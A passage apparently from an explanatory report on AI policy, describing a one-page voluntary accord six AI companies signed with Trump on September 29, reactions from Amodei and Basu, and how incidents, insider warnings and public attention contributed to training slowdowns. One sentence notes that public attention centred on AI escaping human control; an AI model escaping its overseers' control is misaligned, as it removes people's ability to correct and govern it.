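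The government added little pressure of its own. On September 29, Trump had six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, sign a voluntary one-page accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Amodei called it only "a start", and Basu summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

The public's part in the slowdowns was probably indirect. Incidents and insiders' warnings came first, and public attention then made it harder for the companies to carry on as before. That attention was mostly on AI escaping human control, while most organized opposition was about jobs and power bills. Data center protests may have added to the companies' worries about regulation, but there is no direct evidence that they led anyone to pause training.
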